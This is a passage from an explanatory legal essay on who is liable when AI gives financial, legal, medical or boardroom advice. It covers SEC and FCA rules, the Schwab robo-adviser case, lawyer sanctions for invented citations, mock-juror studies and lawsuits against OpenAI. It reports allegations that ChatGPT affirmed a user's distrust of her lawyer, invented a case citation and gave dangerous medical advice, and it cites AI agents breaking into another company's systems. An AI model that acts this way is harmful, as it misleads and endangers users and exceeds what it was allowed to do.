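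An AI agent that trades for its user is even less like a newspaper. Marrero contrasted Seeking Alpha with Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher that the SEC pursued in 2006. Weiss sent trading instructions to some subscribers' brokers for automatic execution, so it effectively had discretion over their accounts. Katten's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha* advises auto-trading platforms and providers of model portfolios to remain vigilant despite the dismissal. An operator would also risk losing the publisher's exclusion if it took money from a fund it recommended, since the Court in *Lowe* distinguished genuine publishers from "touts". A publication that claims to be general but subtly offers tailored advice also risks losing the exclusion, according to National Law Review.

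The tailored chatbot probably falls outside the exclusion for publishers, but whether its operator is an adviser remains open. The operator is an adviser only if it meets every element of the definition. It would also have a First Amendment argument, because the Supreme Court decided *Lowe* on the wording of the Act and did not settle how far the amendment lets the government stop unregistered people from giving investment advice in print.

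### Robo-advisers and the Schwab case

There is no such doubt about registered *robo-advisers*, online services that ask a client about her goals and tolerance for loss and then manage her portfolio by algorithm. The firm is the adviser, and SEC staff said in 2017 guidance that it owes the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser. It should explain to clients how the algorithm works and where it falls short, ask enough questions to give suitable advice, and test and monitor the code.

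The SEC has penalised advisers for false claims about their services. In 2018 Wealthfront paid $250,000 for telling clients it would monitor their accounts for "wash sales", trades that can cancel a tax saving, and then failing to do so. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in its tax-saving programme. In 2024 two other advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

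A far larger case concerned the advice itself. In June 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Of that, $135 million was a penalty, and the rest was profits Schwab gave up, plus interest. Schwab's robo-adviser charged no advisory fee. It kept from about 6% to nearly 30% of each portfolio in cash and placed that cash with Schwab's own bank, which lent it at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients. Between 2015 and 2018 Schwab told clients that it set the cash level through a disciplined method of building portfolios. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk.

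Schwab's conflict of interest lay in a percentage in a model portfolio, and the software applied that percentage to every client, so no employee had to give anyone bad advice. This is the kind of self-serving product that worried ZwillGen. The law could deal with it because Schwab was a registered adviser and owed its clients more than a working product.

The Schwab conflict was also easy to find, since the cash appeared on every client's statement. A language model trained on which recommendations customers accept could come to favour the firm's most profitable funds without anyone choosing this. An SEC examiner would have no percentage to point to, and even the firm might not know about the bias.

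### The withdrawn rule and the SEC in 2026

Schwab got into trouble because it hid its conflict of interest. Its clients' informed consent would usually have been a defence. In July 2023 the SEC, under chairman Gary Gensler, proposed a stricter rule for AI and similar technology. Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use* (2025) explains that advisers and brokers would have had to "eliminate or neutralize" conflicts arising from their use of such technology, so disclosing them would no longer have been enough. They would also have had to keep written policies and records.

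Opponents said the rule would be expensive to follow and would discourage innovation, and that "covered technology" was broad enough to include an Excel spreadsheet. The spreadsheet objection was a good one, because a rule that broad would come close to regulating conflicts of interest in general. The SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others in 2025, under Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins.

A firm that repeated Schwab's conduct today would still be in breach, because withdrawing the rule did not change the fiduciary duty. But the SEC lost a way to deal with conflicts that disclosure handles badly, since clients cannot consent to a bias that the firm has not found and so cannot describe. The rule would not have helped users of general-purpose chatbots unless the chatbots' operators were already brokers or advisers.

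SEC officials have since encouraged advisers to use AI but have left the hardest questions open. In December 2025, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, raised several of them, including whether an AI system's output is investment advice, whether the system must register, and who would be liable, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda*. He asked the industry for comments in a February 2026 speech but still did not say whether a model would need to register, according to Tunstall's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*. The more useful question is whether the model's operator must register.

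Daly has been clearer about what he would like to see. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026) reports that he imagined a small investor questioning an AI agent supplied by a fund or adviser instead of reading a 200-page document. He called the liability concerns "not insurmountable" and invited firms to discuss pilots. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he said in January that advisers may use AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment.

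By October 2026, the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Alois reports in *SEC And AI* (2026) that the SEC then scheduled a roundtable for 9 November on how market participants use AI and what risks it brings.

The SEC's examiners have been more active. Goodwin's *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) notes growing attention to AI alongside the usual checks on fiduciary standards, and InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that examiners are asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use it. These inspections cover registered firms, so the SEC learns little from them about what people are hearing from ChatGPT. In a letter described in Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC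 On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked Atkins about advice that comes through AI agents and said that agents trading on retail brokerage platforms raised serious questions about the accountability of AI developers.

### The British perimeter

The UK has a similar gap. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the board of the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that about 26% of adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while about 9% use traditional advisers. Few people realised that the formal routes to redress would not apply to a chatbot. A customer of an authorised advice firm can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service without paying or going to court, but someone who moved her pension on a chatbot's suggestion cannot. Consumer protection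 law may sometimes help her, though Mills notes the Law Commission's doubts about how well it works for AI.

The FCA's rules apply within the *regulatory perimeter*, the boundary around activities that need its authorisation. A firm is inside if it carries on a specified activity, such as advising on investments, "by way of business". Regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, whereas guidance gives information or narrows the options. The same test applies to any technology, so a firm that gives regulated advice through a chatbot needs authorisation. A general-purpose assistant may produce a similar recommendation, but Mills says such tools can shape decisions "without clearly undertaking regulated activities".

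Authorised firms told Mills that the rules prevent them from offering the kind of personalised help that unregulated chatbots provide. A newer permission, "targeted support", lets these firms make recommendations to groups of customers who share characteristics, but a chatbot can use one person's salary, debts and pension statements. As a result, companies that have accepted responsibility for their advice can offer less of it than companies that haven't accepted responsibility.

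Mills ranks uses of AI by how much they leave for the human to do. At one end, a person uses AI as a tool, and at the other, the AI acts while a person watches. Advice falls in the middle, where the AI recommends and the human decides. Mills finds that the accountability rules inside authorised firms still work well at that stage, but that the regulatory perimeter is already under strain.

Those internal rules include the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals responsible for areas of a firm's business. The FCA approves these managers, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. A manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area and can be held personally accountable for failing to do so. Mills thinks this could restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing fast. No firm asked him to change the regime, but respondents wanted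 guidance on what counts as reasonable steps when an AI system acts with little supervision. A manager may then struggle to show meaningful control, and the FCA may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice.

The regime gives an executive at a bank a personal reason to worry about what the bank's AI adviser tells customers, but it gives no such reason to an executive at a chatbot company outside the regulatory perimeter.

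Mills's first recommendation is therefore to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". He wants the FCA to review general-purpose models within three to six months of his July report, or between October 2026 and January 2027. The review would examine how people use the models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and how the existing tests apply to a conversation. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

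New guidance would be quickest and could establish that some chatbots are already giving regulated advice, but it could not give users rights against a company whose product stays outside the regulatory perimeter. Requiring full authorisation for every general assistant would close more of the gap, but operators might respond by refusing personal questions about money, and most of the people affected have no human adviser to turn to. Mills also mentions the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a particular activity under regulation without requiring full authorisation. This looks like the best fit for a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA could, for example, seek rules against paid placement in answers about pensions without regulating the chatbot's answers on unrelated subjects.

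## Who answers when a professional or a company director relies on AI advice?

Unlike a chatbot company, a doctor or lawyer cannot stay outside the rules for advisers. If a lawyer passes an AI system's mistake on to a client, the client can sue her for malpractice, and the claim looks almost the same as if she had made the mistake herself.

### The elements of malpractice

The client has to prove a duty of care, the standard that the duty required, a breach of that standard, causation and damage. American and German medical law share this framework, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, who group the five elements into three in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

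Suppose an employment lawyer asks an AI system how long her client has to bring a claim. The system answers two years, but the limit is one. She passes the answer on without checking the statute. The client files after 18 months, and the court dismisses the case.

The lawyer owed a duty of care because she had taken the client on, however she did her research. A competent lawyer would have looked up the deadline, so she breached that duty by not doing so. The breach caused the loss if the client would otherwise have filed in time, though an American client must usually also show that the lost claim would have succeeded. The damage is what that claim was worth.

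The AI system barely affects this analysis. The lawyer cannot assign it part of the fault, because it is not a legal person. She also cannot argue that its error was an unforeseeable event that broke the chain of causation, because checking is meant to catch such errors.

A lawyer does not guarantee that all her advice is right. If a competent lawyer would have relied on the same tool without checking further, she has not breached her duty, and the client must seek compensation from someone else. If a junior colleague had carelessly made the mistake, the firm would have been *vicariously* liable, which means that an employer answers for an employee's negligence even when everyone else was careful. Petrin (2026) explains in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that the law reserves the employee's role for humans and legal entities. An AI system therefore cannot be the negligent employee,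 and a firm could owe nothing for an error that it would have paid for if a trainee had made it.

Petrin thinks such accountability gaps are rare, because somebody has usually been careless in choosing, testing or supervising the system. That is probably right while AI systems make mistakes that a competent professional would check for. Gaps will become more common if the systems become so reliable that competent professionals stop checking.

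### Lawyers and invented citations

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most US states adapt for their lawyers, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists the duties it covers: competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour towards courts, supervision and reasonable fees. According to Foley & Lardner, lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the technology or help from someone who has it. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is only guidance, but judges have their own powers to punish a lawyer who files something false.

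Judges have used those powers often. These sanctions are not malpractice awards, and nobody has to prove that a client lost money. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, summarises several of the orders:

- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the federal court in Oregon made orders in December 2025 and March 2026 that came to $110,204.38, the largest US figure involving a lawyer. Counsel had deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported. The court called this a coverup.
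- In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit imposed $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if counsel had been more forthcoming.
- In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

In Ontario, a lawyer who used citations invented by AI must pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure in Canada. Admitting the error may help a lawyer avoid sanctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third took responsibility for the brief even though he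 or she had received it at the last minute.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings, usually fake citations. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. Vaquill AI counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Many entries record only a warning. When a US lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000. The database doesn't include fake citations that no judge noticed.

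Specialist legal products can also produce errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found invented or wrong material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools. Those tools have changed since, but in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026, the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

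National Magazine (2026) criticizes Canada's official responses for all targeting the people who use AI rather than the AI companies, while the number of cases keeps rising. That rise is weak evidence that sanctions don't deter lawyers, because far more of them now use AI. It is also easiest to hold the human responsible when the error is an invented citation, since a lawyer can check in a couple of minutes whether a judgment exists.

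### Doctors and a standard of care that moves

A doctor often can't check AI advice the way a lawyer can look up a cited case. If an AI system recommends an unusual chemotherapy dose because of patterns in thousands of records, comparing the dose with the guidelines will show her that it departs from them, but not whether the departure is justified.

Nicholson Price and colleagues set out a doctor's legal position in a 2019 article in the medical journal JAMA. As HealthExec reports it, a doctor risks liability for harm to a patient after following an AI's recommendation of nonstandard treatment or rejecting its recommendation of standard treatment. On this view, following AI advice is legally safe only when the AI recommends standard treatment.

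That could change, because the standard of care depends on what competent doctors do and know. Courts once tied it closely to customary practice. Many now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done with the knowledge and resources available, and a good AI system is one of those resources. Price and colleagues expected that doctors would first be able to defend an unusual treatment by pointing to the AI, and would only much later be liable for ignoring it. In interviews described by Medical Economics (2025), surgeons did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, but many expected it to become so. Lawyers may face the same change, since the ABA speculates in its opinion that they might one day have to use generative AI.

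A doctor who rejects an AI system's advice would not necessarily be negligent, even if the system beats the average doctor in tests. She has to decide about one patient, on grounds she can understand, and the system may do worse in her hospital than it did in the tests.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a doctor was negligent, after hearing experts from each side. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the theory of Price and colleagues on about 2,000 American adults and analysed responses from 1,356 of them. Each participant read one story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave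 the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The average ratings were:

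| AI advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose, and gave the usual dose instead, scored lower than the doctor who followed that advice. In the later samples, the two scored about the same. This suggests that standard care was not what protected doctors. In every group, the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored worst, which is less surprising because that doctor departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice.

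Tacconelli and colleagues treat their American result as a successful replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so the drop may not mean that attitudes have changed, but it does suggest that the effect is smaller than it appeared in the first experiment. Both studies used a single short story, with no expert witnesses or jury discussion.

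Radiology experiments show a similar pattern and measure something closer to a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. When the story did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell slightly, to 50%, when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose much more, to nearly 75%, when the AI had found it.

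Telling participants how often the AI wrongly calls a scan clear made them more lenient. In the case where the doctor and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. A defence lawyer would want the jury to hear the error rate, if someone has measured it.

Jurors also consider when the radiologist read the scan. The same researchers gave 282 mock jurors a version of the case in which the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist still saw no bleed. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% sided against a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. But reading scans twice takes time, and agreeing with the AI is a quicker way to avoid a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How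 AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reason not to contradict AI, and that patients then go through unnecessary scans and follow-up care. This pressure also makes radiologists less likely to catch the AI's mistakes, which hospitals rely on them to do.

### Can an AI system be a director's expert?

If a board follows bad AI advice, the system's developer is unlikely to be a shadow director, so the shareholders will try to hold the directors liable. Directors of a Delaware company must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they decide. Because they cannot be experts in everything, section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees.

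The protection also covers a director's reliance on "any other person" if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives accountants, lawyers, pay consultants and investment banks as examples of the experts boards use.

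An AI system almost certainly doesn't qualify under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law. Mojica argues in *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) that it is not a "person" and fits none of the provision's other categories, and Petrin reads the provision and its Canadian counterpart the same way. JD Supra notes that California's version also lists specified persons. According to Mojica, every case that has applied section 141(e) so far concerned information from humans. Delaware's legislature amended the corporation law in 2026, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes changes to only three sections, none of them 141(e).

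This result also makes sense apart from the wording. A board can defer to an accountant partly because the accountant has a licence and a reputation to lose and can be made to explain the figures in court, none of which is true of an AI system.

A director might argue that the expert is the company that supplied the system, since boards routinely rely on investment banks, which are also companies. The argument could work for a valuation firm that puts its name to a report its software produced. It is much weaker for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, which never saw the board's question and probably warned users not to rely on the answers.

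The easier way for directors to be protected when they rely on AI is to have an officer present its output. If the finance director runs a proposed merger through an AI system and presents the analysis to the board, the other directors are relying on an officer's report, which section 141(e) covers. A director who puts the same question to the system herself does not have that protection. Mojica leaves open whether directors keep their protection when a human expert has relied on AI. The wording of section 141(e) seems to protect them, at least until they have reason to think that nobody checked the work.

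A director who loses this protection may still avoid liability, because Delaware courts presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis and in good faith, and a shareholder who alleges carelessness must show gross negligence. Delaware also lets companies use their charters to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. But the presumption fails if a court decides that directors who trusted the AI were not informed at all. Petrin therefore suggests that boards treat AI as they would an expert, by using it in good faith, asking it only about what it is good at, choosing it with care and examining what it produces.

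The Federal Court of Australia gave similar advice in *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), which may be the first judgment to comment on directors' own use of AI. The court saw nothing wrong in principle with using AI to get through long board papers. Directors cannot use the amount of reading as an excuse. But the court urged caution about summaries that replace careful reading, and said that technology "cannot displace judgment". It also wanted boards to adopt formal policies instead of tolerating private use. In the UK, directors have a statutory duty to exercise independent judgement, and relying heavily on AI might breach it.

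Petrin thinks a board could eventually breach its duty of care by failing to use AI where it is common and clearly improves results, most likely in risk management and compliance.

### The human nearest the output

In all three professions, legal responsibility falls first on the person who used the AI system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled.

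In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to read about accidents involving generative AI and divide the fault between the victim, the user, the operator and the AI system. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide it again. One juror, who had first given the victim 10%, the user 35%, the operator 40% and the AI 15%, raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the operator's to 30%.

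In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some fault that could have gone to the operator went to the victim, the user or both. The figure was 27% after adjusting for the automatic increase in everyone's share when one party drops out. None of the stories was a malpractice case, and jurors might expect more of a doctor than of an ordinary user, or excuse the doctor because the hospital bought the system.

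The management scholar Shefali Patil says in Medical Economics that AI forces doctors "to flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain". The obvious reply is that the professional chose the tool, knew the client and took the fee. She can check the output, refuse to use the system or insure against its mistakes. A client who has never heard of the developer can do none of this. Her caution may also improve the product. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models how doctors and an AI company respond to liability. In the model, heavy liability for doctors gives the company more reason to invest in accuracy, but doctors use AI too little when their liability is moderate and too much when it is high.

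This reply is convincing for a lawyer with her own practice, who picked the software and could have looked up the deadline. A hospital doctor is in a weaker position because the hospital chose the system and switched it on, and the jury experiments suggest that she takes a risk whenever she disagrees with it. If the hospital employs her, it will usually have to pay for her negligence, but a malpractice finding still counts against her personally. A fair rule would place more responsibility on professionals where they can check the output, and more on the hospital or developer where they can't.

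A malpractice policy that does not mention AI will normally cover negligent advice, whatever tool the professional used, though lawyers' policies often exclude court sanctions. Some insurers want broader exclusions. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for professional and directors' liability policies that would remove cover for almost any claim arising from the use of AI. Insurers have reason to worry, because thousands of doctors may rely on the same model, and one bad update could lead to claims against all of them at once. If exclusions like this become common, an injured patient could win her case against a doctor whose insurance does not cover the claim and who cannot pay the damages.

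## Is an AI adviser practising a profession without a licence?

A doctor or lawyer who advises badly can lose a lawsuit, and the board or court that licensed her can also revoke her licence. A chatbot company never applied for a licence, so no board can suspend it. Its critics have to argue instead that it is practising the profession without one. In 2026 an insurance company and several users or their families made that argument against OpenAI in American courts.

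The United States did not always restrict legal advice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that an 1842 law gave every New Hampshire citizen over 21 the right to practise, and that Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a legal paper because an unlicensed agent had signed it, and explained that the rule protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century companies began to do legal work, so lawyers also had to worry about competition. In 1917 Illinois passed a separate act that bans corporations from providing legal services to customers.

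### General information and personal advice

The insurer's complaint in Nippon Life (2026) quotes the definition of practising law that the Illinois Supreme Court adopted in 1933, which includes preparing court papers and legal documents of all kinds, and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Anyone who does this in Illinois without a licence is in contempt of court. Definitions of practising medicine are just as broad. In California it is a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any ailment without a licence.

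Taken literally, the California definition would cover a woman who tells her brother to take an aspirin. Courts and prosecutors do not apply it that broadly, and they usually distinguish general information from advice applied to one person's facts. A website can say that Illinois gives an injured person two years to sue, but telling a particular man that his claim expires in March is legal advice. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller full of legal forms, because he had not advised any particular reader.

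Licensing rules are harder to apply to software. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that used people's answers to fill in documents such as wills and leases, was practising law. Within months the state legislature exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that the seller of a website that prepared bankruptcy papers had practised law in California, partly because the program selected which property each debtor should claim to keep. Because the defendant was the seller, the court did not have to decide whether the program was a person.

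ChatGPT can do what the bankruptcy website did, for any facts a user types in. OpenAI's best argument for being treated differently is that the website's seller advertised legal expertise, whereas OpenAI sells a general assistant and tells users not to treat it as a professional.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, then stopped paying in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up every claim connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again.

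A year later she came to think that the settlement rested on errors. Her lawyer replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon Life's complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, in which she argued, among other things, that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason.

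By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon says that ChatGPT drafted, or helped to draft, everything that followed. It counts 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the first case, and 44 motions and similar papers in the second, along with 14 requests for the judge to accept disputed claims as established fact. In one paper she cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that, according to Nippon, does not exist. When somebody later asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it supplied a summary. In another paper she demanded proof that Nippon's in-house lawyer had been hurt in an accident, although the judge had already granted him the extra time he needed.

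Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026, accusing it of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement agreement, helping her to abuse the court's procedures, and practising law without a licence. Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other expenses, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The order would matter most to other users.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued the chatbot is not a person and has no legal skill or knowledge to apply. OpenAI also said that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments had merit. On the first two claims, it argued that a system that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent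 those claims require.

Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and, Nippon alleges, knew of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. Nippon also cited OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The report described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, a term people do not usually apply to a word predictor. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while denying that it can give legal advice.

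OpenAI's argument about knowledge is a serious obstacle to the first two claims. To show that OpenAI induced a breach of contract, Nippon has to prove that OpenAI knew of the contract, and it is doubtful that a company knows whatever a user types into its product. The argument is much weaker against the licensing claim, which does not depend on intent. It doesn't matter that ChatGPT is not a person, because OpenAI is a legal person and the question is whether it gave legal advice through ChatGPT. Strangely, Nippon made this harder to prove by suing under the older statute aimed at unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that it did not rely on the 1917 act, which was written for corporations.

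Dela Torre's right to represent herself is a better defence, but it may not cover anyone who helped her. Kalish writes that if a friend had given her the same counsel, the case against the friend would be clear-cut. Nippon's case is also difficult because it was never the client. The 1841 court wanted to protect litigants from incompetent helpers, but here the litigant's opponent is complaining.

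OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to bar people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to the complaint and to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon treats the change as a sign that OpenAI knew people had been using ChatGPT for such advice. A lawyer quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?* agrees that the change could help Nippon. OpenAI takes the terms to show that it does not offer legal services, though this argument would be stronger if ChatGPT declined to provide them.

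The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish published his analysis. A ruling for Nippon would not settle the law in other states, since each defines legal practice for itself. A federal judge applying Illinois law is also only predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide.

### The medical lawsuits of 2026

The plaintiffs in the medical cases are people who took the advice, or their families. The claims below are their allegations, which no jury has yet heard.

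Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, asked ChatGPT in 2025 about dizzy spells and changes in his blood pressure. According to Hansen's summary of his complaint in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, the chatbot told him to rest in his recliner, a regime it called "recliner-based micro-recovery", and said his condition would become urgent only after eight to ten episodes. After weeks of this, a blood clot blocked an artery in his lung and nearly killed him. One of his doctors allegedly said that lying still had caused the clot. Winters sued in San Francisco in July 2026. OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

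Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman living in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took 400 mg of the drug lamotrigine. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped her cut the dose towards zero and reassured her about warning signs, and that doctors called the plan unsafe. She died in 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed the schedule for reducing her dose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

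The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, made a similar claim in May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports their allegation that, on the day he overdosed, ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another California suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke state law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

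The Wan case fits the legal test best. A schedule for reducing one patient's dose of one drug is hard to describe as general information, and a neighbour who wrote one out for her would be prescribing. Winters's case fits almost as well, because the chatbot is said to have attributed his symptoms to a cause and set a treatment. One of his lawyers says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that a physician who gave this advice would be guilty of malpractice. That may be right, but a physician would have a licence, so the closer comparison is with a confident amateur who treats a sick man for months.

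Proving unlicensed practice may not win these plaintiffs much money. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor with no medical licence had left a patient paralysed. New York's highest court held that his lack of a licence did not show he had been careless, so the patient still had to prove that the treatment fell below a competent standard. New York later changed this by statute, and unlicensed practice that injures someone now counts there as initial evidence of negligence. Where the older rule survives, proving unlicensed practice adds little to an ordinary negligence claim.

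In California, private plaintiffs can also use it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a person who has lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law. Both Winters and the Nelson family invoke the Unfair Competition Law. Under it, a court can order a business to stop the practice or return money but cannot award damages, so the claims for damages rest mainly on negligence and defective design. The Nelson family want OpenAI to pause its healthcare products, including ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 "to support, not replace, medical care", as quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

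### Statutes written for chatbots

Some legislators have passed new laws rather than wait for courts to extend the old definitions. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids AI systems to use titles or phrases implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. It applies to both developers and operators, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The state's health licensing boards enforce it, which gives them some power over companies they never licensed. The act does not expressly let patients sue. The Nelson family are trying to sue under it anyway, although Nelson died in 2025, before it took effect.

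The California law is about false appearances, so a chatbot that calls itself "Dr Lee" probably breaks it. One that says it is only an AI and then plans how a user should taper off a drug probably does not, whether or not it breaks the older law on practising medicine.

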